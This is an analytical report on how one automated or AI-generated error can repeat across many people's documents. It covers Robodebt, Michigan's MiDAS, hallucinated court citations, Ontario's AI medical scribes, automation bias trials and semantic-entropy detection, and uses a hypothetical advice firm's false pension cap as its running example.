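Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. They reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained unexplained, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. From September 2016, the government sent 20,000 notices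 a week.

Officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. Many of the others would get an averaged debt by default, including some who had moved house and never seen the letter. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

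Counts of the people affected by Australia's Robodebt scheme vary. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

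### Warnings that did not stop Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to the cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation.

By the end of 2016, the press had run many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. The main body for welfare charities wrote to the responsible minister, explaining that averaging produced false results. Ministers defended the scheme, but the Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at this point.

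The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also examined the scheme and found in April 2017 that it complied with the law. Officials had given a false explanation of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and it cleared four other people. An outside review is therefore a weak safeguard if the reviewer depends on the organisation under review for the facts.

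People could challenge their debts at a tribunal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. A decision could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases with wider legal significance, and that governments make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

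In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. Two months later, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, almost three years after the public warnings and about five years after the first legal advice. Better error detection would have made little difference, since the people who could stop the scheme already had the information they needed.

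Compensation has taken even longer. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. After a court approved a further settlement in June 2026, the total cost exceeded A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due to receive the latest compensation. Money cannot make up for some of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

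### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had already made a similar averaging mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The agency later reviewed roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people.

Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 of those cases. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72% of the reversals (about 4,950 cases), the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which could make someone appear to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

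Staff involvement therefore failed to prevent thousands of false findings, possibly because the staff used the same averaged wages as the computer. The error rate was probably higher in the fully automated cases. Dale (2023), the agency's director, wrote to the state auditor that the system had "a 93% error rate in making false fraud findings".

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He appealed online, but six months later the agency took his tax refund while the dispute was still open. In September 2015, it reviewed the information he had sent and withdrew the accusation, and it later returned his money (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

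Bauserman and others sued in 2015. Seven years later, the court ruled that they could seek damages, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, so some people with false findings against them got nothing from the settlement.

### The cases compared

| Case | Error | Shared component | People affected | Loss | Detection delay | What revealed it |
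|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Some risks counted at a fraction of their size | Portfolio optimiser | Clients with more than 600 portfolios | $217 million | About 26 months | An employee's comparison of two versions |
| Betterment, coding errors | Tax service switched off | Account software and client databases | About 760 accounts, at least 700 with losses | $1.1 million | 31 and 33 months | Questions from a client and an outside adviser |
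| Betterment, scanning change | False claim of daily scans | Website and email text | About 25,000 clients | $1.9 million | None for the change itself, but false claims remained for over three years | Betterment had made the change itself |
| Betterment, portfolio limits | Failure to disclose the limits | Tax software and client disclosures | At least 3,200 accounts | $1.0 million | None for the limits, but 16 months without disclosure | Betterment had designed the limits itself |
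| Robodebt | Income spread evenly over fortnights | Debt calculation rule | More than 400,000 | A$1.73 billion in debts, of which the government collected over A$750 million | None for government lawyers, about 17 months for the public | Legal advice, then complaints and press reports |
| Michigan | False fraud findings, many from averaged wages | Fraud detection system | About 40,000 under review, not all falsely accused | $20 million settlement, plus refunds | About 22 months until automated decisions stopped | Appeals, press reports and official reviews |

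The losses are not directly comparable because some are missed tax savings, some are investment losses and others are demands for money. But in all four cases the error lasted more than a year, and in three of them someone knew about at least part of the problem long before the organisation fixed it.

The delay after discovery matters just as much for an AI tool. If the invented firm found its false pension cap after a few weeks but took another 13 weeks to correct it, 78 more clients would be given the false cap and would lose £93,600 in total, at £1,200 each. Testing could not prevent that loss, because the firm would already know about the error.

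### How generated text differs from code

Ordinary code makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input. Once Betterment knew that its software mishandled joint trust accounts, it could in principle list every account of that kind. A language model's wording varies even when the input is the same, and its answer can too. If the invented firm's tool gives the wrong cap 95% of the time, about one affected client in 20 will get the right one, so the firm can't assume that every letter on the subject is wrong.

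The wrong letters can also be hard to find. A search for "£60,000" would miss a letter that says "sixty thousand pounds", or one that tells the client she has £35,000 of her allowance left after paying in £25,000. If the model left out a warning, there are no false words to search for. A look-back review therefore has to examine what each generated letter means for the client who received it.

AI advice is also harder to test. A single test on a joint trust account would have shown that Betterment's service was off. But if a model answers a question wrong 30% of the time, one test has a 70% chance of missing the error. Ten independent tests reduce that chance to about 3% (0.7^10).

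Programmers can usually trace a mistake in code to particular lines and correct them. An advice firm can similarly correct an old document or a bad prompt that causes an error. If the error comes from the model's training, the firm has no line or document to correct. It can add an instruction about the pension cap, but this may only make the right answer more likely, so the firm has to test the tool repeatedly after the change.

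AI-generated advice has one advantage over Robodebt's notices, which did not explain how the software had calculated the debt. A letter that gives the client's pension cap as £60,000 shows her the figure behind the recommendation. Her accountant could recognise that the figure is wrong, although a client without an accountant might have no reason to question it.

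## Recorded errors in generated advice and professional documents

One missing conversion distorted more than 600 portfolios at AXA Rosenberg, and one averaging rule produced most of the false debts in Robodebt. Researchers have also collected thousands of errors by language models, but these may have many causes. If a thousand lawyers each file a different invented court case, those are separate errors, whereas a firm that sends out a thousand letters with the same wrong pension cap has repeated one error.

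An error is repeated if the same false claim, rule or calculation appears in work for many clients and a shared component explains how it got there. Different false statements are separate errors, even if the same model wrote them all.

The test requires the wording of at least two documents, but many reports of AI errors quote only one or give a total without quoting any. Some well-known cases are therefore hard to classify.

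### AI-written news and money articles

In an early case, the press reported in January 2023 on AI-written personal finance articles at CNET, a technology news site. CNET corrected multiple mathematical errors in them. Some of the articles also appeared on its sister site Bankrate. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a law journal article, Eldar Haber (2026) uses the case to show how faulty text can spread to a company's other publications.

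Everyone who opens a news article reads the same text, so each wrong sum was repeated to every reader, and to Bankrate's readers as well. The mistakes in different articles may also have had a common cause, such as one wrong way of working out interest. Haber's short account doesn't include the cause, the number of readers, or any example of someone who lost money. The models of early 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the case is no guide to current error rates.

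Haber's other newspaper example meets the test more clearly. The publisher Gannett used a service called Lede AI to write sports reports, and the same template errors and placeholder text appeared in fifteen newspapers because their newsrooms all took the same feed without checking it. The placeholder text suggests a fault in the template rather than a hallucination about a match. Readers mocked the stories, and Gannett stopped publishing them. Placeholder text is much easier to notice than a wrong pension cap, which looks like any other figure.

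### Financial advice in incident databases

A full account of a repeated error in financial advice would include the false statement, its source, the number of clients who received it and what they lost. The SEC's orders against AXA Rosenberg and Betterment contain most of this information, but public databases of AI incidents often contain much less.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry on chatbots that gave incorrect guidance about money and ISAs in the UK. The entry is based on one article, The Guardian's *UK consumers warned over AI chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice* (2025), which reports the September 2025 Which? test with the false ISA allowance. Nobody invested any money because of the answers in that test.

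The article also quotes a business owner in Ireland who asked ChatGPT about tax on her self-employed income. ChatGPT used an out-of-date code, and she had to correct it at least three times. She worried that other people with the same question might have relied on the wrong tax credits and rates. She may well be right, because errors from outdated rules tend to recur, but the article describes only her conversation, and she caught the mistake.

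The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its entry *Warnings Issued Over Risks of Relying on AI for Financial Advice* reports a warning from Azets Wealth Management that people who rely only on AI could make costly mistakes, because the tools may miss recent tax changes or personal circumstances. Azets urges people to seek professional advice as well, and has an interest in their doing so. The monitor classes the entry as a hazard, meaning a plausible risk, because the article describes no harm. It labels both the summary and the classification as AI-generated.

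The two database entries on financial advice are a consumer test and a warning. Neither documents a client who lost money, let alone several who lost money because of the same false statement. A researcher who only counted entries might record both as cases of harmful advice.

That is weak evidence that such losses are rare. Usually only the client and the firm read a suitability letter. The client may not know that AI drafted it, and if she pays too much into her pension, she may blame herself when the tax bill comes. Court filings are much easier to study because they are usually public and the other side has a strong reason to check them.

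### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which judges may then follow. Language models sometimes invent these decisions, or cite real ones for points they do not support. The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

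*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, lists court and tribunal decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It contained 979 decisions on 1 March 2026, according to Haber, and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The total is the number of decisions, and one decision may deal with nine false citations. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about.

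The rate of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He does not think hallucinations are a major problem in the courts, because he has found so few cases.

However, the recent figures will probably rise. The four quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin therefore seems to have found more than 200 older decisions after the year ended, and he may do the same for 2026.

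A smaller British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 entries in October. In February 2025, Lee, a barrister, had known of two or three cases. The entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and Lee warns that being on the list does not establish that anyone used AI.

### Separate inventions or one invention repeated

Most of these court cases appear to be separate errors. In one Indiana case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer admitted using AI to draft several briefs without checking the citations. Three of the briefs each cited a different invented case, so finding one would not have revealed the other two.

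The people involved also have little in common except the models they use. A person representing herself in Alaska and a solo lawyer in Florida, for example, do not share a template or a document store. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reported in November 2026 that most of the decisions concerned people representing themselves, and that more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on the internet and the law, studied 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo or small practices.

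Lawyers at different firms may use the same model, and Haber argues that one model can give them the same invented case. This is plausible because Spracklen and colleagues found that invented package names kept recurring when they reran prompts. However, those prompts were identical, while lawyers ask about different disputes in different words. Charlotin's table counts the inventions in each decision but doesn't record matches between decisions. Comparing the invented names across all 2,334 decisions would show how often unrelated people received the same one.

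Specialist legal software would be a good place to look for matches, because many firms use the same product. In early May 2026, three of the 50 most recent decisions on Charlotin's list named such a product as the AI tool. These products search real case law before they answer, but can still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools.

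An error may be more likely to repeat when the cited case is real. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. As with an old tax rate, several people could receive the same outdated case. A check that only confirms that the case exists would miss the error every time.

### From a prosecutor's brief to a judge's order

A Georgia murder case shows how false citations can pass from one document to the next. Land (2026) describes the case, *Payne v. State*, in an opinion for the state's Supreme Court. Hannah Payne was serving a sentence of life plus 13 years and had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft the briefs opposing her request and did not check the cases they cited. The prosecutor then used AI to draft a proposed order for the judge to sign. Lawyers in American courts commonly draft such orders.

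On 12 September 2025, the trial court denied Payne's request in an order that was largely the prosecutor's draft. The Supreme Court found nine citations in the order to cases that do not exist or do not support the points they were cited for. The prosecutor's briefs cited the same cases.

The justices raised the problem at a hearing on 18 March 2026, about six months after the order. The prosecutor at first said she did not believe the citations had been in her draft. Nine days later she acknowledged using AI and identified twelve more faulty citations in the trial briefs. The court found at least one more, bringing the total in the papers before the trial court to at least 22. At least 11 of these also appear in the judge's order.

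The Supreme Court cancelled the order, suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, and told the trial court to write a new order without a draft from either side. It did not decide whether Payne should have a new trial. She had to wait for another ruling because of citations that neither the prosecutor nor the trial judge had checked.

Under the test, these are separate errors that someone copied from document to document within a single case. They affected one defendant, so they aren't an example of one error reaching many clients. But the copying resembles an adviser signing a letter that a tool has drafted. A false statement from one side's argument became part of a court order, and a reader would assume that the judge had checked it.

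Other decision-makers have issued rulings with false citations. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Charlotin lists four invented cases and one invented scholarly work. In India, lawyers for a company director alleged that a tribunal in Mumbai had cited several Supreme Court judgments they could not verify. The Supreme Court ordered a sworn list of the disputed citations, and the matter was still open in May. Bloomberg Government reports that two American federal judges faced criticism in 2025 for publishing faulty rulings.

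### AI notes in medical records

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. An adviser's meeting summary serves much the same purpose.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose 20 suppliers of AI notetakers for doctors. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, asked each supplier for unedited notes based on recordings of simulated consultations. Evaluators found incorrect, invented or missing information in the notes from most of the approved suppliers. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that there were two consultations and that all 20 products had some problem with accuracy.

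The auditor general, Shelley Spence, said that 60% of the 20 approved tools recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and nine made up information.

The scoring system helps explain how these suppliers won approval. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of 530 points, or less than 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. The auditor general recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weighting but agreed to use minimum scores in future.

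The published results do not show whether any of these mistakes would recur. If a tool writes the wrong drug in one note, it may have transcribed one word incorrectly just once, or it may confuse the same two drug names whenever a doctor mentions one of them. A recurring confusion could affect every patient who takes that drug, at every clinic that uses the tool. An evaluator could check for this by running the same recording through the tool several times, then trying other recordings that mention the drug.

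The results also don't show how many patients were affected, because the evaluators used simulated consultations. The OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) also refers to errors in some actual use, but describes harm to patients as a possibility.

The tools may also have improved since the evaluation. The consultant Will Falk objects that it took place several years ago and that newer generations of AI work better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied to the audit that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). Doctors interviewed in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) likewise described the tools as accurate when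 a physician reviews the notes.

The audit recommended that the software require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed only to work with suppliers on whether this was feasible. Even a doctor who reviews the note has to remember what the patient said, which is harder when the note leaves something out than when it adds something strange.

### Public chatbots and school materials

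New York City offered a chatbot to help people with the city's rules. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* reports that the chatbot suggested actions that would break city and federal laws, on topics from food safety to public health. Anyone who followed the advice could have faced a fine.

A city's chatbot gave unlawful advice in a case described by the law firm Foley & Lardner. A chatbot that serves a whole city could misstate a food safety rule to every restaurant owner who asks. But the firm does not say how many people used this one or how the errors came to light, and it mentions nobody who paid a fine after following the advice. The case therefore does not show how often the chatbot repeated any one answer or how much harm it did.

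The same article describes an airline whose chatbot gave incorrect information about company policy. The airline had to pay a refund and legal costs, and it disabled the chatbot. Other customers who asked about the same policy may have received the same wrong answer, but the article does not mention any. Disabling the chatbot protected later customers but did not identify anyone it had already misinformed.

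Houston's school district approved AI-generated teaching materials for 130 schools. Haber cites an opinion article by two professors, also parents, who found misspellings, distorted images and factual errors in them. Each of the many different mistakes could reach pupils in every school. Correcting the master copy could fix an error everywhere, but someone would first have to find each one separately.

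### Whether errors gain authority through reuse

Haber argues more broadly that AI errors can become accepted professional knowledge. A false statement enters someone's work because it is fluent and correctly formatted, and because people tend to trust machines too much. Other professionals then reuse it. Courts, hospitals or government bodies accept it, and later decisions rely on it. With each reuse the statement looks better established, although nobody has checked it. Haber calls this the "Invisible Ripple Effect" and proposes ways for regulators to interrupt it.

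Haber thinks a model's errors spread further than scattered human mistakes partly because they create a false consensus. When people who have never met receive the same false statement, each seems to confirm what the others found.

The recorded cases support some steps of this argument much better than others:

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: a false statement gets into professional work | 2,334 decisions in Charlotin's database | Documented many times |
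| Reuse: someone copies it into other work | The prosecutor's brief and proposed order in *Payne*; Gannett's sports feed | Documented within one case or company, but not between unrelated law firms |
| Acceptance: a court or other institution adopts it | The trial court's order in *Payne*; the Québec arbitrator's decision | Documented in a few cases, which other courts then overturned |
| Later decision: someone relies on the accepted error in a new case | No example in these cases | Conjecture |

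Even the first step is difficult to measure over time. Haber searched American federal decisions from 1980 to 2022 and found none in which a court used the main federal rule on filings to punish a lawyer for citing nonexistent decisions. Such cases are now common, which is good evidence that AI caused most of the increase. But the search used a narrow set of words, and judges have looked harder for false citations since 2023. Haber also argues, citing press reports from 2025, that hallucinations increase as models improve, while Charlotin attributes the recent fall in court cases to better models hallucinating less.

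The best evidence of one AI error reaching many unconnected people comes from software. Haber cites a report by the security company Lasso about a package name that AI models had invented. Someone uploaded a real package under that name, and people downloaded it thousands of times before anyone detected the problem. The number of downloads does not measure how many people were following an AI's suggestion. Haber gives no comparable example from law or medicine.

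The last step in the argument, that false citations change the law, matters most but has the least support. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, quotes an expert who fears that fake citations "misshape the law" because courts use earlier rulings to decide later cases. It also counts at least 13 Pennsylvania cases from 2025 with confirmed or implied hallucinations. These cases show that false citations reached the courts, but not that they changed the law.

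Haber acknowledges that the errors that spread furthest may be the ones nobody knows about, because people learn of an error when someone catches it, and catching it usually stops it from spreading. This is a fair reason not to treat the lack of examples as proof of safety. It also means a longer list of caught errors does little to support the last step.

In law, at least, researchers could test this, because legal databases list the later decisions that cite any given ruling. They could start with the rulings known to contain false citations and check whether the judge in any later decision citing them relied on the false point. Haber offers no detection method and leaves this to future research. Advice firms rarely have a similar index of their letters, so a firm that finds a false statement in one letter may be unable to tell which later letters drew on it.

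The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached a copy of an invented decision, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling, with a watermarked warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, then loaded the full text of the fake case into their databases and added links to the cases it cited, which led to other fakes. For a short time, a lawyer could have found the invented decision in the databases that lawyers use to check whether a decision is real.

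Within a few days, both companies had removed the text, added warnings and replaced the fake case with an image. By June 2026, other courts had cited the real *Mata* ruling 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one had cited "Varghese", which it used to explain the danger of invented cases when it disciplined a lawyer.

This is good evidence that a publisher can stop a false statement from spreading, even after it reaches a trusted database. But "Varghese" was an unusually easy case because it was famous and the judge had labelled it as fake. A law librarian had also spent that evening refreshing both databases to see what would happen, and emailed contacts at the companies the next morning. The false citations in the Georgia order had no watermark, and six months passed before the Supreme Court questioned the prosecutor about them.

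## Why checking answers one at a time misses repeated errors

The judge in the Georgia murder case signed an order with at least 11 faulty citations, and advisers at the invented firm approve six letters a week with the wrong pension cap. In both cases, the people responsible for the documents missed the errors. Firms can have software check each draft too, but most of it also reviews one answer at a time. This suits random errors, but when an error repeats, whatever makes the first copy look right makes the others look right too.

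### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of it with older automated systems, for example in aviation, and more recently with AI in medical diagnosis. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it can make people follow wrong advice and miss problems that the tool did not flag. An adviser who approves the 58-year-old's letter does both. He accepts the £60,000 cap, and he does not ask about her earlier withdrawal because the draft does not flag it.

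Training does not remove the tendency to trust AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions offered to half the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

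The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. However, both groups had AI suggestions, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done without any.

Experience helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The invented firm's tool builds trust in a similar way, since 194 of its 200 weekly plans are sound.

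### Whether people learn to distrust a bad tool

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people grow wary of an AI model that is repeatedly wrong, as an adviser might be expected to after months with a faulty tool. American students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

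| Fifth question | Students learned the right answer after each conversation | Switched, after four right answers from the model | Switched, after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

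Students who learned the right answers trusted the bad adviser less, though 61% still followed it on a question they were unsure about. The other students' behaviour showed no sign of distrust, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues mention financial advice as a field where feedback may come late. An adviser who approves a letter with a false pension cap today may not hear about the error for a year or more, when that letter is one of hundreds.

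When GPT-4.5 gave only its answer in the third experiment, 17% of students adopted it on the last question, compared with 42% after the model argued with them in conversation. A draft letter's influence on an adviser probably falls somewhere in between, since the letter gives reasons but can't respond to doubts.

The extra persuasion might come from the explanations, the exchange itself, or both. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a similar concern plausible but finds no study that tested it directly.

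Two remedies have some support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. An adviser could write down which contribution cap applies before opening the draft. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial, in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 and half of its suggestions contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured warning light based on ratings from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light would still show green if all three models shared the same error.

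### Too little time to check

Checking takes up time that AI is supposed to save. At half an hour each, the invented firm's 200 plans would need 100 hours of checking a week, or almost three full-time employees. Accounting Today's *Humans* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said employees review all of its content before using it. A similar share said employees check no more than a fifth of it. David Wood, an accounting professor quoted in the article, estimates that 95% of the AI errors he has seen were small hallucinations that someone pasted into a document without review. This is one person's impression, but it fits the court cases in which lawyers filed citations they had never looked up.

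People also check less when they have a lot on their minds or when checking is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer to AI more often as its output becomes harder to verify. An adviser can check the spelling of a name in a second, but to check the pension cap they have to remember that a second cap exists, find the current figure, and look up whether this client has drawn flexible income. The errors that cost clients most may be the ones a busy reviewer is least likely to check for.

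### What one file can reveal

A reviewer's spotting rate is the probability that they recognise the error when they see an affected file. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors who reviewed AI drafts caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

Suppose the firm's advisers have a spotting rate of 30%. In 26 weeks they would correct about 47 of the 156 faulty letters and send out the other 109. This could happen even if every adviser who spots the error acts responsibly, because someone who sees a wrong figure in a letter naturally corrects that letter. Each adviser sees only a few affected letters a year, and somebody who finds one has no reason to suspect the others. A higher spotting rate would mean more corrected letters, but the error won't stop unless someone reports it.

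Advisers also differ in how often they spot the error. One who often works with semi-retired people may recognise the false cap every time, while one who has never learned the rule will miss it every time, so rereading the answer won't help. A check by a colleague who took the same training course may add little.

Some errors stand out in a single document. Accounting Today describes a medical organisation whose AI system tried to order 20 cases of gloves instead of 20 boxes, and someone caught the mistake during manual review. A reviewer can see that an order is too big by comparing it with what the organisation normally uses. But most clients' letters contain the £60,000 cap, so comparing one letter with what is normal makes the error look right.

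### What finance staff believe about missed errors

*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey by Macabacus, which sells software for preparing and checking financial models and documents. In the survey, 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of that group, 46%, or about 29% of all respondents, chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The remaining 38% of respondents were confident that no such error had got through.

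The survey measures what people believe. Someone who answers that an error probably went unnoticed is guessing, and the 38% who were confident could also be wrong, since people can't remember an error they never noticed. The respondents used Macabacus's products, and the company benefits if they worry about mistakes. The title of its press release, Macabacus's *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), also overstates the result, because the question included errors that only reached colleagues. Many respondents work in investment banking and private equity, where the documents are very different from a suitability letter.

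The answers about checking are a little more reliable, because people know roughly how they spend their time. Of the respondents, 85% said they spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. If that is right, many of the respondents who believe that errors get through also work in places where people do check.

Randall reports that 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. Junior staff often produce the drafts that senior staff review, so some errors may reach the reviewer in work that a confident colleague has already approved.

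### Why clients rarely notice

The client has the strongest reason to care about a mistake but is badly placed to notice it. Suppose an AI draft understates a fund's annual charge by 0.3 percentage points. On a £50,000 investment, the client pays about £150 a year more than expected, but ordinary market movements can change the investment's value by several thousand pounds in a month. The loss is hard to distinguish from these larger, unrelated changes. Jones and colleagues similarly argue that real-world outcomes depend on so many things that people can't easily attribute a failure to the assistant.

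Repeated errors are harder to notice when the harm takes years to appear. A pension shortfall may appear only at retirement, after the client has changed jobs, moved house and perhaps replaced the adviser. Even a client who traces the shortfall to the letter can't tell whether other clients' letters contain the same mistake. Many losses, like those of most Betterment clients, are also too small to investigate.

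Most people who use chatbots directly do seem to check the suggestions they get. In Yonder's survey for the FCA, which covered six types of financial product, the share who compared AI's suggestions with other information ranged from 62% for credit cards to 80% for home insurance. Between 14% and 25% followed the suggestion. The figures are self-reported, but the pattern was consistent across the products.

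If a chatbot quotes last month's savings rate, a user can catch the error by checking the bank's website. But if it leaves out an exception to a pension rule, the next website the user checks may leave it out too. A user who does find a mistake protects only himself, because the chatbot will give the next person the same answer. An advice firm's clients have less reason to compare sources at all, because they are paying someone to know the rules.

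### Asking the same question several times

When a model is guessing, its answers often vary, so software can submit the same question several times and check for disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues developed this idea into a measure called semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a test of it in *Nature* in 2024.

*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the procedure. The software collects several answers to one question. A second program sorts them into groups by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so that "sixty thousand pounds" and "£60,000" count as one answer. The share of answers in a group C is p(C), and

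semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

The sum runs over all groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread over more groups.

| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All different | 2.30 |
| Groups of 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 |
| Nine with the wrong cap, one with the right cap | 0.33 |
| All with the wrong cap | 0 |
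| All with the right cap | 0 |

In the last two rows, ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones, so the check passes a systematic error. The invented firm's tool would score zero about 60% of the time. In most other cases it would score 0.33, which a firm might well ignore.

Farquhar and colleagues themselves treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem, as *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out. Tan and colleagues, who identified errors that came back in all 16 answers, later measured the size of this problem by comparing several detectors on four models and two sets of questions. The scores below give the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

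| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

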